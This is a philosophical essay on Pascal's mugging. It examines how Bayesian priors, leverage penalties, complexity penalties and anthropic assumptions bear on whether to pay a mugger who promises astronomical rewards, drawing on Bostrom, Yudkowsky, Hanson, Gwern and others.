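*Pascal’s mugging and Bayes*, a post on LessWrong, works out how far the evidence alone can move her. Let f(N) be the prior probability that giving $1,000 to a stranger will save exactly N beings. The stranger then asks for $1,000 and promises to save N beings. By conditionalization,

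P(saves N given asked) = f(N) × P(asked given saves N) / P(asked)

P(asked given saves N) can't exceed 1, so hearing the request multiplies the prior by at most 1/P(asked). At a philosophy conference, where people try out Pascal's mugging on each other, that factor could be less than 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick, the factor would be a few billion at most. Both are tiny compared with a googolplex.

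The post describes an awkward consequence for anyone who would pay the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ after hearing him out. If hearing the claim raised its probability by a factor of at most 100, Pascal's credence beforehand should have been at least 10⁻¹⁸. The mugger promised 10¹⁸ happy days and the wallet was worth one, so Pascal would have at least broken even in expectation by handing it over before the mugger spoke. For a promise of 10²⁰ days, he should have offered his wallet to strangers unprompted.

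This doesn't quite show that Pascal should pay strangers who stay silent. If everyone with such powers asks for money, a stranger who doesn't ask has no powers. But suppose one in a thousand of them keeps quiet. A stranger's silence then makes it about a thousand times less likely that he has powers, and Pascal could offset that by imagining a slightly larger number.

People don't run up to strangers to give them money. One commenter on the post suggests that listeners give a claim a much higher probability when they hear it, "as a sort of reflex". Someone who has never heard of Pascal's mugging behaves as if f(N) added up to zero. Once she hears of it, she has to choose a prior above zero, and she may not have enough information to choose a sensible one.

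Her starting point is better described as unawareness than as a credence of zero. The step from no credence to one in 10 quadrillion isn't an update on evidence, so the limit of 100 doesn't apply to it. Pascal probably picks that figure because it sounds very small. He could check it by asking whether he would have assigned a hundredth of that probability to each stranger he passed that morning. If not, he has either treated the mugger's word as stronger evidence than it can be or set his prior too high. This check can expose an inconsistency, but it doesn't tell him which credence is right.

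### Whether the claim is evidence at all

Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count at least a little in his favour. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, think it counts against him. They judge that a person with the power to hand out quadrillions of happy days is much less likely to attempt this mugging than a person without it, because someone with that power would have little reason to want a wallet.

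That is a good reason to distrust him, but people without powers hardly ever tell this story either. Suppose one in a million of them does. If one in a thousand beings with real powers would tell it, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in the mugger's favour. If only one in a billion would, the ratio is 1,000 to 1 against him. Maya has no experience of such beings to help her choose between these figures.

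Her choice makes little difference to the calculation. The evidence could cancel a promise of a googolplex lives only if she were confident that a being with real powers had about a one in a googolplex chance of talking to her like this. Nobody knows enough about how such beings behave to be that confident, so only her prior could protect her from the mugger.

### A prior that falls steadily

*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* argues that the prior does protect her, as long as f(N), the probability of saving exactly N beings, never rises as N grows. Under that condition, f(N) is the smallest of the N probabilities f(1) through f(N). These can't total more than 1, so f(N) can be at most 1/N.

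This limit isn't enough by itself. If f(N) were 1/N and the factor were 100, the mugger's offer would be worth 100 lives, and Maya should pay. But a steadily falling f(N) can't stay that high, because the sum of 1/N over all N is infinite. Eventually N × f(N) must shrink towards zero, so the mugger can't keep making his offer more attractive by naming larger numbers.

Suppose f(N) = c/N², where c is a constant. With the factor of 100, an offer to save N lives is worth at most

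100 × N × c/N² = 100c/N

If c is one in a trillion, an offer to save a million lives is worth 10⁻¹⁶ of a life, and an offer to save a googol lives is worth even less, so Maya can refuse to hand over her wallet.

However, she also has to consider what might happen if she gave money to someone who had promised nothing. Her expected number of lives saved is then the sum of N × f(N) over every N, which is

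c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Adding every term up to a googol gives only about 2 ten-billionths of a life, and adding every term up to 3↑↑4, a number with 3.6 trillion digits, gives about 8 lives. Under this prior, Maya has reason to refuse the man who names a number, but her expected utilities still fail to converge, as de Blanc's theorem describes.

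The mugger can exploit this by promising to save "at least N" lives. The post's author expected that such promises wouldn't be a problem for any reasonable f(N), but they are for c/N². The chance of saving at least N lives is about c/N, so even if Maya counts each success as only N lives, the offer is worth up to about 100c however large N is. If she counts the larger successes in full, the sum is infinite again.

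One reader of the post pointed out a different problem with oddly precise numbers. Any particular one has an extremely low prior, but the stranger is also extremely unlikely to name it. Suppose one stranger in 100 picks a 100-digit number at random and offers to save that many lives. The chance that a given stranger names any particular number is then about 10⁻¹⁰², so the request could multiply the prior by almost 10¹⁰² instead of 100. For a typical number of that length, the limit on the offer's value rises from roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹⁸ × c to about 180c. The factor of 100 therefore applies only to numbers that muggers often use.

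### Round numbers

A complexity prior favors numbers with short descriptions, so it can be higher for a larger number than for a smaller one. A googol takes so many fewer bits to describe than a typical number of about the same size that its prior is about 10⁸⁵ times higher. Adding even one person to a promise can make it more probable. A googol minus one takes two more characters, or 16 bits, to write than a googol, so a promise to save a googol minus one people is 65,536 times less probable than a promise to save a googol.

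The post treats this as a reason not to use complexity for f(N). It argues that the number of people who suffer in a real universe would look random to anyone who hadn't simulated the universe and counted them, whereas made-up numbers tend to be round. On this view, a promise involving 3↑↑↑↑3 people is suspicious because the number is easy to write down.

A critic in the discussion replied by imagining a universe where someone builds a computer of unlimited power, simulates our world on it, and contacts a person inside. He threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people because that is an easy number to think of, and then types it into his program. Each step is improbable, but the product of their probabilities is still far larger than 1/3↑↑↑↑3. I think the critic is right about this case. A being who can create any number of people may well pick a simple number for the same reason a liar would. The author's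 point works better for populations whose size nobody chose.

### Naming a probability before the offer

In *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*, Peter Baumann objects that Pascal must state his credence in any promise before he hears the reward. He compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. Likewise, if Pascal's credence is 1/n and the mugger then offers a reward of m, the mugger wins whenever m is greater than n.

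Baumann concludes that Pascal shouldn't assign the same probability to every reward, since he should think a large reward less likely than a small one. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the essayist Gwern agrees and tries to prove that no single probability can apply to every reward. One of his arguments is that every whole number the mugger might pay must have a probability above zero, but that infinitely many positive probabilities would add up to 1 or to infinity. He calls both "ridiculous answers".

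This is a mistake. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … has infinitely many positive terms and adds up to 1, as the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes should. The only restriction is that the probabilities can't all be equal, which was also true for Maya's infinitely many unseen explanations. Pascal can therefore give a positive credence to every amount the mugger might pay, provided the credences shrink fast enough.

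The argument also doesn't rule out a minimum credence for the question the mugger actually asked. "He would pay 10 if he promised 10" and "he would pay 1,000 if he promised 1,000" can both be true, so the probabilities of such statements can add up to more than 1, and every one of them could be at least 10⁻¹⁶.

Gwern's other argument comes from computer science. The mugger might be a robot running any program, so asking Pascal for a probability amounts to asking what fraction of all such programs keep their promises. This resembles Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, which no program can compute. Gwern infers that Pascal should refuse to answer until he knows the details of the offer. But knowing the amount doesn't make an arbitrary program predictable. If that unpredictability were a reason to have no credence before the offer, it would also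 be a reason to have none afterwards.

### Unlimited powers

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, another LessWrong post, argues that Baumann is wrong to expect the probability to keep falling. If the mugger has magic, he uses the same magic to deliver a quadrillion happy days as to deliver ten. Most of Pascal's doubt is about whether the magic exists, and that doubt doesn't grow with the size of the promise.

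A reader disagreed. Suppose Pascal gives a credence of 10⁻³⁰ to the mugger having magical powers and keeping any promise he makes. If the mugger then promises an easy card trick, Pascal should be perhaps 80% confident of seeing it. The reader concluded that Pascal has to revise his credence when he learns what the promise is, and should revise it sharply downwards if the promise is astronomical. The post's author answered that a card trick doesn't require magic, and that the chance of the mugger doing it by magic would still be tiny.

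The example shows that a modest promise can be far more credible than "any promise", but it doesn't show that a vast one can be far less credible. Let U be the hypothesis that the mugger has unlimited powers and always keeps his word. If U is true, he will deliver whatever he promises, so the chance that he delivers can't be lower than the probability of U. If that probability is above zero, Pascal's credence that he will deliver can approach zero as the promises grow only if hearing a larger promise makes U less and less likely. Beings with unlimited powers would then have to be increasingly reluctant, compared with liars, to name such large rewards. Pascal could assume this, but he would need a theory of how such beings talk. He could instead give U a credence of zero, as another reader recommended, but that would break Cromwell's rule.

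Hiller and Hasan's dialogue continues Bostrom's story from this point. Pascal refuses to give any odds until he hears the reward, so the mugger asks him for a formula instead. Pascal says that the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The chance of receiving one day is about one in a billion, and no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. Pascal also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ, which makes the whole offer worth a few billionths of a day.

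The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that if he promises x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. This cancels the 1/2ˣ in Pascal's calculation. Each further term now adds nearly a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many terms, so the sum is infinite. Pascal gives the boss's story a credence of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but multiplying an infinite sum by that credence leaves it infinite. Pascal then proposes a new formula, with 2ˣ in place of x, and the sum becomes tiny again.

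The mugger complains that this is ad hoc, and Pascal admits that he chose the formula to get the answer he wanted. The complaint is partly unfair, because Pascal had never thought of the boss, and someone who becomes aware of a new possibility may reconsider the credences he would have started with. But Pascal needs a reason for a steeper formula other than wanting to keep his wallet, and he doesn't offer one.

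### Allowing for bad estimates

Pascal might also distrust the probability he gives. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), his friend Arnauld advises him to plan for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell which kind he has met and guesses at random. His guess carries no information, so the chance of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whichever he guesses. Each mugger asks for his guess and then offers a reward that, by that guess, makes the deal look worth 1.5 wallets.

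| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Apparent value in days | Value after allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 |

Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and accept the one who seems less honest, because a very low guess at the probability of payment lets the mugger promise far more. He finds this bizarre. The correction also gives him no reason to refuse Bostrom's original offer, which seemed to be worth 100 wallets and is still worth about 50. A stronger tendency to overestimate small probabilities would justify a larger discount, but Russell's Arnauld concedes that the discount is always finite, so a large enough promise outweighs it.

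### Do opposite hypotheses cancel?

Many people's first reaction is that the mugger might just as well do the opposite of what he says. *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an "anti-mugger" who will give Pascal an even larger reward if he refuses. The post argues that the mugger's presence in the alley is no reason to take him seriously while ignoring the anti-mugger.

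Hiller and Hasan develop the idea more carefully. They think the mugger's trick is to draw attention to remote possibilities on one side of the choice without mentioning the matching ones on the other. For every unlikely reward for handing over the wallet, Pascal can find an equally unlikely and equally large reward for keeping it, so he may ignore both. But he must still count the small risk that his driving adds to climate change, because no equally probable benefit offsets it. This is an advantage over a rule that ignores every small probability, which would exclude that risk too.

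Critics of the forum post said that its anti-mugger could be used to argue against any act. For example, someone who wants to give to an animal charity could imagine a demon who will torture everyone on earth if she does, and make the torture as bad as she likes. Hiller and Hasan's version avoids this because it pairs the demon with an equally likely one who will torture everyone if she doesn't give. The two cancel, so the decision depends on the ordinary benefits of the gift.

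But the pairs must match exactly, since, as Yudkowsky warned in *Pascal's Mugging*, even a tiny difference would decide the matter. The stranger's promise gives Maya a reason to expect a difference. Suppose that before he speaks, she gives a credence of 10⁻³⁰ to his saving a googolplex lives if she pays, and the same credence to his ending that many if she pays, so the two cancel. He then makes his promise, and she judges that he had a 0.2% chance of making it if he would save the lives and a 0.1% chance if he would end them. If the overall chance of hearing it was 1%, her credences become 2 × 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻³¹. The difference of 10⁻³¹, multiplied by a googolplex, is still an enormous number of lives.

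People who commented on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about which way the difference would go. One said that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate. Another replied that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, and that if he is lying about that, he has opened with an outrageous lie for profit. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* added that the mugger's offer also draws attention to rival hypotheses, such as that he is an evil tempter. If Maya finds the tempter hypothesis more likely, she should keep her wallet, but a minute probability still determines what she does, and she would have to refuse even if paying had some large, ordinary benefit.

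Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to assign more expected value to one side than to the other, not that the two sides are equally likely in fact. They may be right, but he can lack a reason to favour either side without judging them exactly equal. If he did judge them exactly equal, the slightest further sign that the mugger was honest, such as a correct guess at how much was in the wallet, would oblige him to pay. A prior that fell in proportion to the number of lives at stake would stop any difference in expected value between the two sides from growing with the size of the promise, and the economist Robin Hanson has suggested a reason to adopt such a prior.

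## Priors that fall as the payoff grows

In a 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's original post, Hanson proposed that states of the world in which many people get hurt should have "a low correlation with what any random person claims" to be able to bring about (quoted in *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*). Yudkowsky later called this idea a leverage penalty.

Suppose the mugger is honest, and a million lives depend on whether one person gives him her wallet. If Maya doesn't yet know which person in this story she is, she should give herself about a one-in-a-million chance of being the one with the wallet, and multiply that by her credence that the world is like this at all. People reason the same way about ordinary things. Suppose Maya hears a rumour that the council will pick one of the town's 50,000 residents at random to decide whether the hospital closes. If she thinks the rumour is 1% likely to be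 true, her credence that she will make the decision is 1 in 5 million. The mugger's story differs only in that he chooses how many people are involved.

The argument doesn't require exactly one decider. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for a decision, and up to ten such decisions to settle any one person's fate. A count then gives the limit:

1. At most 10 × 10 = 100 people decide any one person's fate.
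2. A population of M people therefore contains at most 100M pairs of a decider and a person affected.
3. Someone who decides the fate of X people takes up X of those pairs, so at most 100M/X people can be in that position.
4. A person picked at random has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

Multiplying that chance by X lives gives at most 100 lives, whatever X is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* derived a similar limit on the prior from the requirement that probabilities sum to at most 1, but Hanson's argument also covers round numbers, which a complexity prior favours.

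Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal 10¹⁸ more happy days of life, so a prior that penalizes offers by the number of people affected doesn't penalize this one. Yudkowsky counts the parts of a causal network instead, and Pascal's days can serve as the parts. If the offer is genuine, only one of the more than 10¹⁸ days in his life is the day he meets the mugger, so a day picked at random has less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being that day. Reasoning about oneself as a random day is questionable, but not obviously more so than reasoning about oneself as a random person.

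A passer-by who overhears the offer should be nearly as sceptical as Maya, even though the passer-by decides nothing, because in a universe of a googolplex people hardly anyone stands beside the person who decides everyone's fate.

### Adding a complexity penalty

The leverage penalty doesn't by itself give Maya a reason to refuse. If her credence that the mugger will save N lives is exactly 1/N, his offer saves one life in expectation, which is a bargain at five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines someone who accepts this reasoning and asks the mugger to save N/500 lives for a penny instead. Her credence then rises to 500/N, so the offer still saves one life in expectation.

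A longer list of hypotheses makes matters worse. Suppose she gives probability 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on. Each hypothesis contributes one life, and the sum is

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The probabilities themselves also add up to infinity, so they couldn't form a prior at all. Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the leverage penalty by the usual penalty for description length. A hypothesis that takes K bits to specify and puts N lives in her hands gets a prior of roughly 2^−K × 1/N. Its contribution is

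2^−K × (1/N) × N = 2^−K

and these contributions add up to no more than 1.

In the earlier series about Maya's replacement parcel, the fifth hypothesis contributed a number with almost 20,000 digits. With both penalties it contributes 2⁻⁵⁰, and the whole series sums to about a thousandth of a life. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the combined prior because the prior has no computable lower bound. Computing a lower bound on 2^−K/N would require knowing how large N is, and no program can work that out for every hypothesis.

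Yudkowsky also asked what the world would have to be like for these probabilities to be accurate, since a penalty on probability is a claim about what is true and not only advice about what to do. His best answer was a multiverse in which every possible program runs. Each universe has an amount of reality that halves with every extra bit of its program, and this amount is divided among the universe's parts, so a person in a universe of N people has only 1/N of it. He gave this quantity a silly name, "magical reality fluid", so that he wouldn't mistake it for an explanation. He offered the combined prior as the best idea he had for an artificial intelligence that must act on expected utilities, and later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

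### The hole in the sky

*Pascal's Muggle* takes its title from the main objection to the penalty and from the Harry Potter books' word for a person without magic. In the objection, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his victim refuses because she puts the probability that he will do so at about one in a googolplex. A gap then opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. When he asks again, she believes that he runs the world as a simulation, but she still refuses because she doesn't believe that he will save a googolplex people.

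Her arithmetic is correct. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, so the table shows how much evidence would bring each prior up to even odds.

| What is at stake | Prior | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸⁰ centuries of life | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 bits |
| A googol lives | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 332 bits |
| A googolplex lives | 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 googol bits |

Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience can't favour any hypothesis by a factor of more than 10 to the power 10²⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁶ bits. This is a generous ceiling, but it is far below a googolplex, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. There is always some chance that her neurons have rearranged themselves at random and produced the whole scene, and that chance, though tiny, is far greater than one in a googolplex. Evidence can't multiply a prior by more than 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability of seeing that evidence.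 Her credence is therefore above zero, as Cromwell's rule requires, but nothing she sees in her lifetime can make it more than negligible.

Yudkowsky's second example is harder to dismiss than the claim from a man in an alley. A physicist shows a colleague some short equations that explain dark energy and fit every telescope observation ever made. The colleague works out that, if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support a googolplex people. A war today could prevent those people from existing, so people alive now would be in a position to affect a googolplex others. The colleague rejects the equations for that reason. Sharing the responsibility among everyone who has ever lived doesn't help, since dividing a googolplex by a hundred billion barely changes it.

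The colleague has reasoned too quickly, because Hanson's argument concerns which person one is and doesn't make large universes improbable. She can accept the equations and doubt instead that she lives on the original Earth before the great expansion. She may be one of many simulated people who only seem to live then, or she may be hallucinating. But whatever she observes, she must still be almost certain that she is not where she appears to be.

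### Stakes that evidence can reach

The prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ in the table comes from a case that Yudkowsky takes seriously. Suppose there are no aliens within reach and our descendants could turn the galaxies into about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, for a century or less each. If they share responsibility for that future, and up to ten comparable decisions can settle each life, the chance that a randomly chosen century of life belongs to one of them is at most

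10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

Overcoming a prior that low takes 226 bits of evidence, which is not much. The eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. Most of that data has no bearing on the question, but the evidence is strong enough if the experience is 10⁶⁸ times more probable for an early human than for someone else. Yudkowsky thinks it easily could be. If we take the world at face value, almost everyone who has the experience of looking round an ordinary room on Earth is on Earth.

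The answer changes if later civilisations run simulations of their ancestors. If 10²⁰ simulated people see the same room for every real one, a person who sees that room has only one chance in 10²⁰ of being real. But that conclusion depends on a belief about simulations, which the leverage penalty doesn't require.

Yudkowsky argues that it is inconsistent to take a low prior at face value but not the evidence against it. Someone who starts with a one in a million chance of doing anything important, and discounts every sign that she is doing it because deluded people see such signs too, will never change her mind. The same scepticism should make her doubt that she is an early human, which is much less probable to begin with. If 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to preventing extinction, being one of them is only 10⁷ times rarer than being a human born so far, so 23 more bits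 of evidence would make up the difference.

Even so, it is hard to be sure that any piece of evidence is worth 226 bits, because people make mistakes and have delusions far more often than once in 10⁶⁸ occasions. Yudkowsky's reply works for someone who accepts that her senses are broadly reliable, but it doesn't help anyone who seriously worries about simulations.

### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky noticed that the woman under the torn sky could be more sensible without giving up her prior. Suppose she had thought the chance of seeing such a thing that day was less than one in a billion, and that the mugger would certainly produce it if he were honest. The likelihood ratio is then at least a billion, so her credence rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N. Multiplying by N lives gives

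(10⁹/N) × N = 10⁹ lives

She hands over the five dollars and tells him that she doesn't believe a word of it.

Her behaviour now depends only on the evidence. She would value the offer the same if the mugger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3. This is a large improvement on both the victim who pays because the number is bigger and the one who ignores the evidence in the sky.

But the figure of a billion lives does not include the complexity penalty. Suppose the mugger's story takes 332 bits to specify, apart from the number of lives. The offer is then worth about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a life before the sky opens and 10⁻⁹¹ afterwards, so she should keep her money. To justify handing it over, she would need about 332 bits of evidence, which she could get in principle. The combined penalty therefore removes the number of lives from the calculation and leaves her to judge how complex the story is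 and how strong the evidence is. Those questions are difficult, but they also arise when the stakes are small.

Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious" and was nervous about someone who pays while giving the claim a credence of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Critics on LessWrong developed the worry by adding a side bet. Suppose the mugger says that, if he is telling the truth about the lives, there is also a gold coin under Maya's doormat. A bookmaker offers her a million to one against the coin. Most people who had just watched the sky split would risk a dollar. But the mugger's remark gives her a reason to expect the coin only if she thinks he may be honest, and her credence in that is still around 10⁹/N. She therefore turns down the bet because she is almost certain the mugger isn't honest, yet she still pays him. Expected utility theory permits this combination, but it is hard to believe that anyone's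 opinions really work that way.

### Evidence that is only imagined

The mugger can turn the victim's reaction against her without opening the sky. Suppose Maya admits that if it did open, she would give his story a credence of at least 1 in 100. Suppose she also thinks there is at least one chance in 10¹⁵ that it will. Then

P(story) ≥ P(sky opens) × P(story given sky opens) = 10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻¹⁷

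Her present credence can't be anywhere near one over a googolplex. Even if she refuses to estimate how likely the demonstration is, the mugger can appeal to the limit on how strong the evidence a human receives can be. If a demonstration that multiplies her odds by at most 10 to the power 10²⁶ would convince her, her prior must already be at least about 1 in 10 to the power 10²⁶. He can then multiply that prior by 3↑↑↑3 lives to argue that she should give him five dollars.

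Yudkowsky casts himself as the victim in this exchange. He agrees that the real thing would convince him and that his position is logically incoherent, but he still refuses to pay. He defends this by arguing that people have limited computing power, and gives a mathematical comparison. Someone who can't see how to prove a theorem X might give it a probability of 50%. Then a friend shows her a lemma Y, which is probably true and makes X obvious, and she gives "X and Y" 90%. Her answers are inconsistent, because X can't be less probable than "X and Y". But she made no mistake that a person with a finite brain could have avoided, and she will now raise her probability for X too.

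In the same way, if the sky really opened, Yudkowsky would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a small prior. He would hand over the money, ask the mugger how to estimate probabilities, and listen carefully. This is the non-Bayesian correction he recommended for misjudged complexity, but here he adds the condition that someone must actually produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

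The theorem fits that condition poorly, because she changes her mind as soon as she thinks of a lemma, without anything happening in the sky. If Maya has already worked out what she would believe after the demonstration, she has done the computation and can no longer cite limited computing power as a reason not to use the result. Yudkowsky could answer that she hasn't really done it, because an actual demonstration would come with many details about how the mugger's world works, and she can't predict what she would make of them. That is a fair reason to hold her estimate of 1 in 100 loosely, but not to think the right figure is one over a googolplex.

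Yudkowsky also argues that small priors are unavoidable. The mugger asks him whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements in a row and be wrong only about once. He admits that he couldn't, but says he can't raise the probability of every strange claim for that reason, because the total would exceed 1. That is true for an endless list of claims, but the number of mutually exclusive hypotheses anyone can consider in a lifetime is far below 10 to the power 10²⁶. Maya could give each one she considers a prior larger than 1/3↑↑↑3 and still have nearly all her probability left over.

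Revising a prior after a shock is often sensible. When all five of the food inspector's strips came out positive, she reconsidered what she would have believed at the start. But she had never thought of contaminated strips, whereas Maya has already assigned a probability to the mugger being honest. A rule for revising Maya's prior would have to specify how large a shock is enough and what prior replaces the old one. Yudkowsky's version doesn't specify these, so as it stands it is closer to an admission that 1/N was never his credence.

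Suppose Maya allows for error in her prior by assigning a one-in-a-million chance that the leverage argument is mistaken. If it is mistaken, she falls back on the complexity prior, which gave the promise of a googolplex lives a probability of about 10⁻³²³. Her credence in the promise is then at least 10⁻³²⁹, and the expected number of lives is again 10 to the power (googol − 329). The leverage penalty therefore keeps the expected number small only if she is almost perfectly certain that the penalty is correct.

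### How steep the penalty should be

Hanson's argument penalizes a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people at stake. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern tried to show that this is the only safe rate. If the probability of payment falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can keep raising his offer until the victim accepts. If it falls faster, he can split one large offer into many small ones that each look credible.

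It doesn't avoid the second. The table applies three rules to a mugger who wants $20 and shows the expected payment from each offer, where R is the promised reward in dollars.

| Chance of being paid | $20 for $20,000 | $20 for $5 million | 1 cent for $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/√R | $1.41, refuse | $22.36, accept | $0.03, accept |
| 0.1/R | $0.10, refuse | $0.10, refuse | $0.10, accept |
| 1/R² | $0.00005, refuse | $0.0000002, refuse | $0.10, accept |

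A mugger who makes the last offer 2,000 times collects his $20 under every rule, including the proportional one in the middle row. Yudkowsky's haggler exploited the same feature when she asked for fewer lives at a lower price. Gwern's conclusion would hold if the probability depended on the reward per dollar asked, because splitting the offer doesn't change that ratio. But then a mugger would become more credible by demanding more money for the same promise.

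Gwern adds that the victim would lower the constant in her rule each time a mugger failed to deliver, so her total losses would be finite. This helps against promises of cash by a set date, but it helps less against a promise to save people outside the universe, because she will never find out whether the mugger kept it.

He also hoped to derive the penalty from description length. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 is short in ordinary notation but could be very long in some other language, and he guessed that its average length over all languages would equal its size. He asked for help making this precise. Even if he was right, a description N bits long would give a prior of 2^−N. That is vastly smaller than 1/N, and he had rejected penalties that steep.

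His objections to Hanson are different. He argues that if the chance of affecting X people starts at 1/X, we should start by giving humanity perhaps one chance in a trillion of doing anything about global warming, since trillions of people may live with the results. That seems much too pessimistic. But it takes only 40 bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a trillion, and the penalty is smaller when many people share the decision. If 8 billion people together affect a trillion, the prior is about 8 in 1,000.

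The other objection concerns infinite universes, and it damages the argument itself. In a finite population, the average number of fates each person decides can't exceed the average number of people deciding each fate. An infinite population has no such limit. If everyone stands in a line, and person 1 decides the fates of persons 2 to 11, person 2 those of persons 12 to 21, and so on forever, then everybody decides ten fates, yet no fate has more than one decider. The same arrangement works with a googolplex in place of ten, and then being in a powerful position is not rare at all. Gwern thought that a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on current cosmology. Yudkowsky suspected that if the problem appears only with infinity, infinity itself may be the problem. But Maya can hardly give an infinite universe a credence of zero, and the penalty has to hold there too.

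### Larger and larger populations

Expected utilities can also fail to converge when populations are finite, if there is no limit on how large they might be. The LessWrong post *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* argues that the leverage penalty doesn't prevent this for someone who values every life equally.

The dispute is over how to reason about one's own place in the world. Under the self-sampling assumption, Maya treats herself as a random member of whatever population exists, so it counts heavily against the mugger's story that she would have to be the rare person who meets an honest mugger. Under the self-indication assumption, she also gives more weight to worlds that contain more people in her situation. A world with N times as many people then gets N times the weight, which cancels the penalty of 1/N.

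The post uses a bet to defend the self-indication assumption for people who care equally about everyone. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and each person may bet on which it is. In the two-person world, a bet on "two" pays twice because both people win it. So someone who wants the best total result should accept odds of up to 2 to 1 on "two", as if the two-person world were twice as likely.

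This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on the mugging. One person in a billion hears an offer like the mugger's from a fraud, and each honest mugger controls 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Maya considers more and more possible worlds, and each row includes all the worlds in the rows above it.

| World added | Prior | Honest offers | Fraudulent offers | Expected lives saved by paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
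| 10¹⁰ people, frauds only | about 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ people, one honest mugger | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0 | 10⁷⁹ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ people, frauds only | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 10⁹¹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10²⁰⁰ people, 10¹⁰⁰ honest muggers | 10⁻²¹ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0 | 10⁹³ |
| 10²⁰⁰ people, frauds only | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10¹⁹¹ | 10⁻⁶ |

In the third row, the large world full of frauds restores the leverage penalty, so she should keep her wallet. In the fourth, an even larger world removes the penalty again. The post compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … ends at 0 or at 1. Making the larger worlds somewhat more complex doesn't make the sum converge, because the populations grow much faster than the priors shrink.

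Maya can escape the mugger by adopting the self-sampling assumption, as some philosophers would. But the betting argument suggests that this assumption fits badly with counting every life equally, and the mugger can exploit only people who count lives that way.

She could also escape if the total amount of reality were fixed, as in Yudkowsky's multiverse. If her own share were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total, no mugger could control more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as much as she has. A mugger who claimed to control more would be implying that her share was smaller than she thought. The post's author accepts that expected utilities would then converge, but sees no strong reason to believe in such a total. Without one, weighting some regions of the universe more than others would mean caring less about certain people because of where they are.

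### Refusing as a policy

*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". Its author says his credence in the mugger's powers is much higher than five in a googolplex, but he would still refuse to pay. He says he would pay after the hole appeared in the sky.

The two cases differ in whether lying is profitable. Muggers carry guns because guns get people to hand over money. If people paid anyone who named a large enough number, liars would learn to name large numbers. A policy of refusing keeps them away. But someone who tears open the sky has gone to more trouble than five dollars is worth and could get the money more easily, so paying him doesn't encourage frauds.

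This is good advice about frauds and explains people's instincts rather well, but it doesn't rebut the calculation. One commenter pointed out that all these reasons concern the ordinary world, and that without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs everything in it. Another added that someone who valued those lives would keep paying frauds and look for more money when she ran out. The author replied that his policy also affects how people in other worlds choose, including the ones he might save. He then said that before meeting any mugger, he has to treat the chance of an honest one as negligible, and that at that point his probability "really is that low", which brings a very small prior back into the argument.

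### Dogmatic priors

Some philosophers call it dogmatic to adopt a prior that rules out vast payoffs because of the trouble they cause. The case for adopting one anyway starts from the flaws in the alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends risking any gain, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory recommends giving up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows one prospect to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

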